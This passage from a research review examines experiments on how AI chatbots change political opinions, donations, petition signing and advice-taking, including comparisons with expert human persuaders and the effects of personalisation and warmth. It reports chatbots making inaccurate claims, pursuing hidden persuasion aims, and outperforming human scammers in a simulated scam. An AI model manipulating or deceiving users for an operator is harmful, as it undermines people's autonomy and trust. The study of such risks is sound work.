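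The chatbot conversations also took several times longer than a short video advertisement. The median participant exchanged seven turns with the chatbot and received 614 words from it. The advertisement may well have changed opinions more per minute of attention.

A second experiment in November 2025 had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 argue against participants' own views. All four were persuasive, with average effects of 18.7 points for Claude, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini and 11.8 for Grok. The older Claude model had also ranked first in August. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude moved 16.7 per cent of people and Grok 10.7 per cent, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

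All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for one of the two policies and 11.8 when it argued against one. The models may make the liberal case better, or conservatives on Prolific may be easier to persuade. The design cannot separate these explanations, because the people who heard the case for a policy were those who had opposed it.

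The models almost never refused. In the first experiment, every chatbot carried out its persuasion task, and in the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead. An operator can apparently get such a model to do political persuasion simply by asking it to.

### Why many claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. Suppose someone opposes public ownership of the railways because of the cost. A chatbot can answer within seconds with figures on fares, subsidies and dividends, and examples from two or three other countries. The person has probably never heard most of this and has no reply ready. Checking it would take an hour, but the chatbot's next message arrives at once. Each claim that seems sound adds a small reason to change their mind. A human campaigner could make the same points but would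 struggle to recall them all on demand.

The team measured this by counting checkable claims. Chatbots instructed to use facts made the most claims and moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots given plain instructions. Chatbots instructed to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values were less persuasive. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness that the experiments produced, and for 75 per cent among commercial models. Participants also reported learning more from the more persuasive chatbots.

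However, telling a chatbot to use facts may make it sound more expert or more serious, as well as changing how many claims it makes. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was strong, at 0.77, but it is based on only eight kinds of instruction, and the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99. A referee raised a similar objection to Lin and colleagues' first draft, which had only observed which tactics went with persuasion, and asked for experiments that deliberately varied the tactics.

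In the Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gap between the opposing chatbots from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This is the best evidence that facts account for some of the persuasion. Chen and colleagues reply that a ban on facts might make a model worse at conversation in general. A person discussing a candidate's economic policy without mentioning any facts would probably sound evasive too.

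Their own results are the main evidence against a simple rule that more information persuades more. They used the same instructions as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. The effect depended on the model, as the November 2025 results show (in percentage points, averaged over both issues).

| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
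| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5's persuasive effect fell by almost half when it was told to concentrate on evidence. With plain instructions, its estimated effect was the highest of all, so Claude ranks first only when the two conditions are averaged. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Citing sources and numbers was not linked to persuasion. Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, was the tactic most strongly linked to it, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given plain instructions. Open rebuttal was linked to smaller shifts in opinion. But these ratings cannot show whether the tactic or the shift came first, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person is already persuaded, or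 keep rebutting because the person still disagrees.

The three studies are easier to reconcile if facts are necessary only up to a point. Removing facts clearly makes models less persuasive. Adding more made the models of 2024 and early 2025 more persuasive, but it helped only some later models, perhaps because the later models already gave enough evidence without special instructions. Chen and colleagues also rated how prominent the evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims, so the two teams measured slightly different things.

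### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

A persuader who needs many claims has an incentive to be less careful about them. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from their conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the 500 most promising conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

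The evidence leans against the idea that false claims did the persuading. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. The team also found no link between inaccurate claims and larger shifts in opinion after controlling for the total number of claims. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely compared lying with honesty. A subheading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* therefore goes too far in stating that AIs persuade equally well whether they lie or tell the truth. The false claims seem more likely to be a side effect of pushing a model to produce claims, since it runs short of solid ones and uses weaker ones instead.

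An operator may not need false claims. David Rand, a senior author on both December studies, said in an article on the AI news site AIhub that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Lin and colleagues also found that their pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate statements than their pro-Harris one, although they had instructed both to be truthful. The size of such a gap depends on what counts as inaccurate. The AI model that checked the statements gave 20 out of 100 to a passage on Trump's support for school choice, partly because the passage was one-sided. It gave 0 to both a passage praising Harris's transparency and one praising Trump's integrity. These last two passages are more opinion than fact, and one referee had asked how anyone could fact-check such claims.

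### What remains after a month

Influence that disappears within days would fail the second test for soft control. Lin and colleagues questioned their American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent replied. They compared each person's change right after the conversation with their change at the follow-up, and report that about a third of the original effect remained on average.

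This method can mistake an error in someone's first answer for lasting persuasion. Suppose a woman's real position is 70, but she answers 66 the first time because she is in a hurry. She then answers 70 after the conversation and again a month later. She appears to have moved 4 points and kept them all, though the chatbot did nothing. Lin and colleagues tested their method with simulations, but assumed that the first two answers were exact. Comparing the two groups again at follow-up is a more direct check. About a quarter of the effect was left by then, less than 1 point on the scale, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The groups still differed by 3.0 points in stated votes for Harris, but did not differ at all in stated votes for Trump.

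Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects, so they had a better chance of detecting what remained. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 per cent of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another, or 3 to 4 points out of roughly 9. Part of the effect of one conversation on a policy issue therefore seems to last for weeks, but the evidence on well-known candidates is too weak to tell whether the same is true for them.

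If monthly conversations each added 9 points and each gain faded at that rate, the total effect would level off at about 15 points, but none of the three studies tested a second conversation on the same issue.

### Paying people to talk

All three studies show what a persuasive conversation does once it happens, but they take receipt for granted, because the researchers arranged the conversations.

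Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, which suggests that they did not find the conversations a chore. Weighting the sample to match Britain's population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. But the participants had chosen to spend time on surveys, and they had nothing else to do in those nine minutes if they wanted to finish. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the median participant typed 68 words and received 757, so much of the conversation consisted of reading. Hackenburg and colleagues describe people's willingness to sustain demanding political discussions outside a survey as a critical bottleneck.

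The comparison with advertising depends on this too. On tuition fees, the chatbots moved 20.3 per cent of people and the advertisement moved 13.5 per cent, so a chatbot campaign would need to reach about two-thirds as many people to have the same total effect. Chen and colleagues showed the advertisement to people who had agreed to watch it, and at home many viewers would look away. But a campaign can buy a slot during a football match and reach millions who never asked to hear about tuition fees, whereas each of them would have to read several hundred words on the subject for a chatbot to reach them.

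## Comparisons with human persuaders and effects on action

Governments, parties and companies already pay people to change minds. A chatbot gives them a new capability if it persuades better than those people, or if it persuades equally well and can talk to far more of the public at once. Soft control involves what people do as well as what they believe, so it also matters whether a conversation changes people's actions or only their survey answers.

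### Early models roughly matched people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared models with people directly and found no average difference in persuasiveness. Across seven studies and 17,422 participants, the models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 behind to 0.09 ahead. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point. Before this pooled evidence was available, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveyed individual studies and credited AI systems with "human-level or even super-human persuasiveness" in areas including politics and charitable giving.

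The result comes from old models. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons it found, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7. In seven of the 12, people read a single message rather than having a conversation. Two measured only how effective readers thought a message was.

The results behind the average also differ a good deal. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the variation between results to real differences between the studies. Rogiers and colleagues report that in one of the seven studies, 43.5 per cent of readers agreed with propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 47.4 per cent for propaganda written by people. In another, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found Claude 3.5 more persuasive than people who had a financial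 incentive to persuade.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes the more favourable results for AI in newer studies to better models and live conversation. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues supports the role of conversation more than that of better models. When they considered model, format and topic together, conversations did better than single messages, but the GPT-3 models did better than GPT-4, and the Claude models did worse. They warn that twelve comparisons are too few to separate so many factors. A direct contest between current models and skilled people is a much better test.

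### A contest with debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. A website randomly matched each participant with an AI model or a human persuader who was online at the time, without telling them which. Each pair then discussed a position on British policy by text message, typically for 14 minutes. The team instructed the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to persuade by providing information. It measured shifts in opinion against an active control, using the same 0 to 100 scale as in its 2025 study.

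The researchers gave each group of human persuaders more help than the last. The first group were ordinary survey workers. The second were the best of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The third were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. In a separate study, the AI faced professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. All the human persuaders except the survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

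| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill clearly helps, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the ordinary workers did, but not enough to match the AI. Among participants who began opposed to a position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders. The researchers also estimated the individual effects of 275 human persuaders in the first two studies. The best of them moved people 9.9 points, less than the AI average of 13.9.

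A second study tested whether coaching could close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made about 50 per cent more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, by an estimate that treated each study's AI results separately.

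Limiting the AI's speed and length narrowed its advantage much more than coaching the human debaters did. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points. This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade largely by supplying many claims.

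The tie makes it less likely that these models have some insight into people that a good debater lacks. It is little reassurance about soft control, though, because an operator has no reason to slow its chatbot down. A 14-minute conversation also costs about £33 in wages at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, so an operator would gain a lot even from a chatbot that was only as persuasive as a canvasser.

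The contest suited the AI in some ways. Debaters train to speak and canvassers work face to face, but here both had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared text or write while they waited for a reply. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, and a friend or a family doctor may well do better. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) treats persuasion as including relationship-building, mass persuasion and shaping what a whole society takes for granted, and a quarter of an hour of text tests little of that. The contest shows only that a leading model is now better at persuading strangers about policy by text message than the best people the researchers could find.

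The AI's lead over human persuaders shrank with time. In September 2026, the researchers had 2,782 participants from the three studies of opinion rate the positions again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Some of its influence therefore lasts for most of a year, but only about a seventh of the initial effect of a single conversation remains.

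### Donations to Save the Children

A fourth study in the same series measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot about a neutral subject. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Participants then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

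The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' true effect could be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The direct difference between Claude and the canvassers, 14.7 pence, is more reliable, with a plausible range of about 11 to 18. Claude got more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did.

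The study shows that an AI can persuade people to give money, not just to agree, and can do so better than experienced professionals under the same conditions. But the sums were small, and the researchers had given participants the money moments earlier. AppcoUK's real campaign raised about £36.50 per donor, which people gave from their own money. Canvassers who are good at that job may not be especially good at soliciting pennies by text message, so the study does not show that Claude would outperform them on the street.

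### Petitions and people who already agree

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on a more political action, signing a petition. The participants were 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice. Each person discussed one of eight real petitions with a chatbot, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. The researchers instructed the chatbot to get a signature without revealing that aim. They counted people as signing only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button.

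In the first experiment, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that had discussed something else. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher. The second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and instructions designed to prompt action, so the larger effect can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave an extra 8 pence of their bonus to the organisation. When they could raise more money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, they clicked 2.3 more times on average, and that difference depended partly on one petition about child poverty.

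Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue moved opinion more than most other approaches but produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign produced a rise of 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from a shared value to a pledge produced 20.6. A chatbot free to mix all the approaches produced the largest rise, 23.7 points.

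The correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight approaches and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. Neither differs reliably from zero, and the researchers conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. That seems right as a warning, but the evidence for it is weak. With only eight approaches, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8. The approaches also differed little in how many signatures they won, which left little variation for opinion to predict. And these correlations compare approaches with one another, so they do not show whether an individual who changed her mind became more likely to sign.

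The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who already did. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation. Suppose 50 people support voting reform and 10 of them would sign a petition for it if asked. If a chatbot persuaded another 15 of these supporters to sign, it would more than double the signatures without changing anyone's view of voting reform.

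Mobilising people gives an operator less power than changing what they want, because it depends on existing supporters. It can still decide a close contest. If two parties have the same number of supporters and 60 per cent of each side votes, they tie. If a chatbot raises turnout among one party's supporters to 63 per cent, that party wins by about 2.4 percentage points without anyone changing their opinion. The operator would need to know which users to encourage, or have a user base that already leans one way. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting, so the 19.7-point figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect on turnout.

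Persuasion can also change people's opinions without changing their actions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories. The chatbots moved belief substantially in both directions, but only the arguments against had much effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote. People who came to find a conspiracy more believable were apparently not much keener to spread it.

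### Following a chatbot's advice

Most people who let a chatbot influence their actions have probably asked it for advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

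The difference of 16 points between the groups is a better measure of influence than the figure itself, because 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed advice. The difference is still imperfect, because the chatbot made more suggestions about personal problems than about hobbies, which gave people more chances to follow at least one. The two groups also received different kinds of advice, and going to bed earlier may be easier than taking up the cello. Nobody checked what people had done, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some would surely have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, because people often ask for advice about something they have half decided to do.

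More worryingly, the importance of the advice seemed to matter little. More than 60 per cent of people reported following advice even when a separate AI model had rated it as high-stakes, meaning consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. The researchers found little measurable benefit. People who talked about a personal problem felt slightly worse afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People may therefore keep acting on a chatbot's suggestions without much evidence that it helps them, and a chatbot with a hidden agenda could exploit that habit. But this chatbot had no agenda, and people are not wholly uncritical. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

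*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) observed a decision instead of asking about one. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. They rated the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice, and the AI far more trustworthy. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could all be due to chance.

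With roughly 140 people in each group, Maier and colleagues could have missed a change of a few pounds, but they would hardly have missed a rise of a fifth of the prize, or about £20. Claude raised donations to Save the Children by that proportion. The most likely reason for the difference is that nobody had told ChatGPT to raise money. When asked directly what it would do, ChatGPT gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adjusted to the people it was talking with, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as for the human advisers. In this study, the model's own strong preference was not passed on to users, and a general push towards giving would have needed an operator to ask for it.

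The result also shows that people can rate an adviser as convincing and trustworthy without changing what they do. In other settings, trust and compliance go together. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated scam in which the fraudster befriends the victim before asking for anything. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. The scammer makes a specific request, as the donation and petition chatbots did, but the lottery adviser did not.

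### From a small act to lasting conduct

The petition and donation experiments made acting very easy. People could act straight after the conversation, on the same screen, and had to give up only a minute or some of a bonus they had just received. Most of the behaviour that a government or company would want to control is harder to bring about. Voting takes a trip or a postal form, and changing one's newspaper or refusing a vaccine means sticking to a decision while friends and family argue against it. Hackenburg and colleagues say they do not know whether their petition results extend to behaviour with higher stakes.

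According to an old argument, small acts lead to larger ones. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked residents of Palo Alto, California, for a small favour, such as signing a petition to keep the state beautiful. About two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front garden. Nearly half of those who had been asked to sign the petition agreed, compared with 17 per cent of people who had received no earlier request. Later reviews found that the effect is real but usually much smaller. If it held for chatbots, signing one petition could make people more likely to agree to the next request, which the organisers could send to the email address they already had.

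The only direct test so far found no sign of this. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They no longer detected any effect of the first conversation, whether with Claude or a canvasser. They could have missed a modest lasting effect, but the original effect of 21 pence had clearly shrunk.

Apart from that repeat offer, the evidence on delayed action comes from self-reports collected by Luettgau and colleagues. None of these experiments had a chatbot argue for something demanding and then checked weeks later whether people had done it. The results so far suggest that a chatbot influences action most in the minutes after a conversation, when the person already partly agrees and the action takes only a click. That could be enough for an operator who needs many people to do one easy thing at a chosen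 moment, such as signing a petition before a deadline or donating during an appeal. In Estonia, where citizens can vote online, that action could be voting. Getting people to join a boycott or change their habits would require the chatbot to raise the subject repeatedly.

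## Whether personalised and friendly chatbots persuade more

An operator who wants to raise a subject repeatedly needs users who keep coming back and listening. A chatbot might help with this if it has information about the user, is warm, or takes the user's side. People who worry about AI persuasion often treat these features as one, but a chatbot can have one without the others. For example, a bank's chatbot may have access to a customer's salary and debts and still be curt.

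Knowing facts about someone should mainly help with acceptance. A chatbot that supports a new tram line could tell a shopkeeper about extra customers and a parent about safer streets, and skip arguments that neither cares about. Warmth should mainly help with receipt, because people spend more time in company they enjoy. Agreement, or sycophancy, could help with both, because people may return to a chatbot that takes their side and may trust its judgement more when it matches their own.

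Users find it hard to tell personalisation from friendliness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) that people rated a friendly chatbot as more personalised than a cold one, by 13 points out of 100, even when the chatbot remembered nothing about them.

### What personal facts add

The best-known experiment on personalisation is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, arguing a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.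 Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with personal facts was the most persuasive. People who faced it had 81 per cent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who faced a human without such facts, though the plausible range is 26 to 161 per cent. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22 per cent higher than with a human who also lacked them, a difference that could be chance. Humans with the facts were no more persuasive than humans without them, perhaps because they had so little time to use them.

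Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personalisation. The version with personal facts had about 50% higher odds of persuading people, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100, which is fairly weak evidence for such a famous result. The advantage over humans was also uncertain on topics where people held strong opinions. In every other kind of debate, people tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue, so part of the personalised chatbot's lead comes from the poor results of the other opponents.

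In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tailored messages to people's personality and moral values, whereas Salvi and colleagues had used demographic facts. ChatGPT and an earlier model wrote advertisements for iPhones, trainers and a weekend in Rome, along with appeals for exercise and climate action. An extravert, for example, might see an iPhone advertised as a phone for the life of the party. Of the 33 effects tested across 1,788 participants, 30 favoured the message that matched the reader, and 20 were statistically significant.

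Other researchers found that personalisation made little or no difference to persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that political messages tailored to people's demographic details were no more persuasive than untailored ones. They note that their result may be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring, because they tested only one model and one way of instructing it. In the larger British study by Hackenburg and others (2025), no form of personalisation increased persuasion by as much as 1 point.

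Much of this conflict arises because the teams made different comparisons. Most of Matz and colleagues' tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one, such as an advertisement for extraverts shown to an introvert. Suppose readers rate a matching advertisement 5 out of 7, a general one 4.5 and a mismatched one 4. The test would show a gain of 1 point, but an advertiser who switched from general to matching advertisements would gain only half a point. Only the last of the team's studies included general advertisements. People who saw a personalised advertisement for the Rome trip said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a general one. For trainers, the difference could have been due to chance.

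The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was and what they would pay, while the political studies that found little effect measured opinions. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports better ratings for political advertisements that suit the reader's personality, but people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their vote. In a preregistered experiment where each participant saw only one version of a message, Matz and colleagues found that matching the message to the reader raised its ratings but had no reliable effect on what people said they would pay or donate.

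Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers on the 2024 paper, put more weight on the type of data. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny says demographic facts may be too broad to help much. Knowing that a woman is 45 and has a degree is little use in predicting which argument for a tram line would persuade her. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the results well. Salvi and colleagues got their gain from demographic facts alone, while the chatbots in the 2025 British study had each person's own explanation of their opinion and still gained almost nothing.

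The length of the replies may explain more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered a lot. They suspect that personal facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style hardly differed with or without them. A chatbot that can make 20 claims in a conversation has room for most of the arguments a user might care about, and the user's replies soon reveal what matters to them. If this is right, personalisation helps most in a short advertisement or notification and least in a long conversation.

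Telling people that a message is tailored to them may not protect them. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and those participants still preferred the ones that matched their own. But each group had only about 160 people, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in the effect.

### Where "65 per cent more persuasive" comes from

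Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, writes that personalised AI content is 65 per cent more persuasive than messages from humans or from AI without personalisation. This figure has spread through the press and probably comes from Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The closest match in the research is their finding that, leaving out ties, personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time.

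The 64.4 per cent figure is a win rate that excludes ties. Suppose 40 of 100 matched pairs of debates, one with personalised GPT-4 and one with a human, end in a tie. GPT-4 then does better in about 39 of the other 60 and the human in 21. If they were equally persuasive, each would win 30. The figure measures how often GPT-4 came out ahead, not by how much, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 was 64 per cent more persuasive. It is equivalent to the 81 per cent result, because odds 1.81 times as high give a win rate of 1.81 / (1 + 1.81), or 64.4 per cent.

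TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed* keeps the words "of the time" but, like Lachman, also applies the figure to the comparison with non-personalised AI. The 64.4 per cent refers only to the comparison with human opponents. The same conversion for GPT-4 with and without personalisation gives about 60 per cent. A forum post, Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot subtly reshaping your mind?*, omits personalisation and describes AI as 65 per cent more persuasive than humans, although GPT-4 without personal facts was not reliably more persuasive than they were.

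*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the paper, gave the odds figure as 81.7 per cent. This figure is easy to misread in a similar way. If 30 people in 100 would agree with a human opponent after a debate, odds 81 per cent higher would mean about 44 in 100, an increase of less than half. Salvi and colleagues put the simple average difference at 0.36 points on their five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is still a large effect for ten minutes of debate.

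### Five days of relationship advice

A debate with a stranger leaves little time to use personal information. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, followed 992 people through five daily conversations with a chatbot, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes, about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. The control group's chatbot kept no information from one day to the next. The memory group's chatbot received a running summary of earlier conversations, and the survey group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values.

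Personalisation made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot. Participants chose from seven pictures showing themselves and the chatbot at different distances, and average closeness rose by about 0.6 of a step over the five days, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about them. Willingness to take advice also rose in all three groups. Each day, participants rated the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" from 1 to 7, and agreement in the control group rose by about 0.3 points over the same period.

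On the first day, though, people were less willing to act on advice from the personalised chatbots, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. The survey group's gap had shrunk by about half by the end. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone before they have built any rapport. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Unlike the control group's chatbot, however, it already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, and something in those instructions may have made the advice less appealing.

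The study also included a small test of behaviour, in which participants listed uses for a paperclip and earned a bonus for each physically possible use. They could ask an AI assistant for ideas, but some of its suggestions were impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. In an unplanned analysis, the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones.

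Memory may have more effect on how much people disclose. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, yet the memory group didn't describe its conversations as any more intimate. This analysis was also exploratory. If the result holds up, a chatbot with memory could gradually collect more information about its users without their noticing, although the evidence so far suggests that such information does little to make its arguments more persuasive.

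Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the differences between groups show the effect of personalisation. The results can't show what caused the changes over time, because every group used a chatbot every day. People may have grown more willing to act on advice because they came to trust the chatbot, because they learned to ask it better questions, or because some days' topics produced advice that was easier to follow. The figures also exclude the roughly one in ten people who started the study but did not complete all five days.

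After the study, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before it. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might have caused this even without a chatbot, and a group that spent the same time writing a diary would have shown whether it did. A diary group couldn't rate its closeness to a chatbot, so the better comparison for closeness is people who talk with the chatbot once and rate it again later.

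### Warmth over a month

Kirk and colleagues made roughly that comparison in the companionship trial mentioned earlier. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later, though the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary a model's warmth and little else. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Theirs had five settings, ranging from a cold chatbot that was formal and kept its distance to a warm one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in building a relationship. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold settings, in points on a scale from 0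 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| It understood me and I felt connected to it | +10.3 |
| I was sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| I relied on it | +2.7 |
| I felt comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| It was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
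| I intend to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warmth changed how people felt about the chatbot much more than how far they relied on it. Reliance, which changed by less than 3 points, is the closest of these measures to influence because it covered acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The warm chatbots' lead in engagement also shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People liked moderate warmth best and liked the strongest setting less. Commercial models seem to be moving towards moderate warmth, since the typical model released in 2025 was a little more than halfway there from neutral.

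The subject of the conversations mattered more for reliance. The researchers assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to discuss British policy. The personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points relative to the policy conversations, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This is better evidence of growing reliance than the upward trends in *Tailored to you*, because both groups had the same number of conversations and differed only in what they discussed. But people who discussed policy every day came to rely on the chatbot less than those who used it as a confidant, and policy is what a political operator would want to influence.

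Personal memory again had little effect. Participants noticed clearly when the chatbot remembered them, yet they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful.

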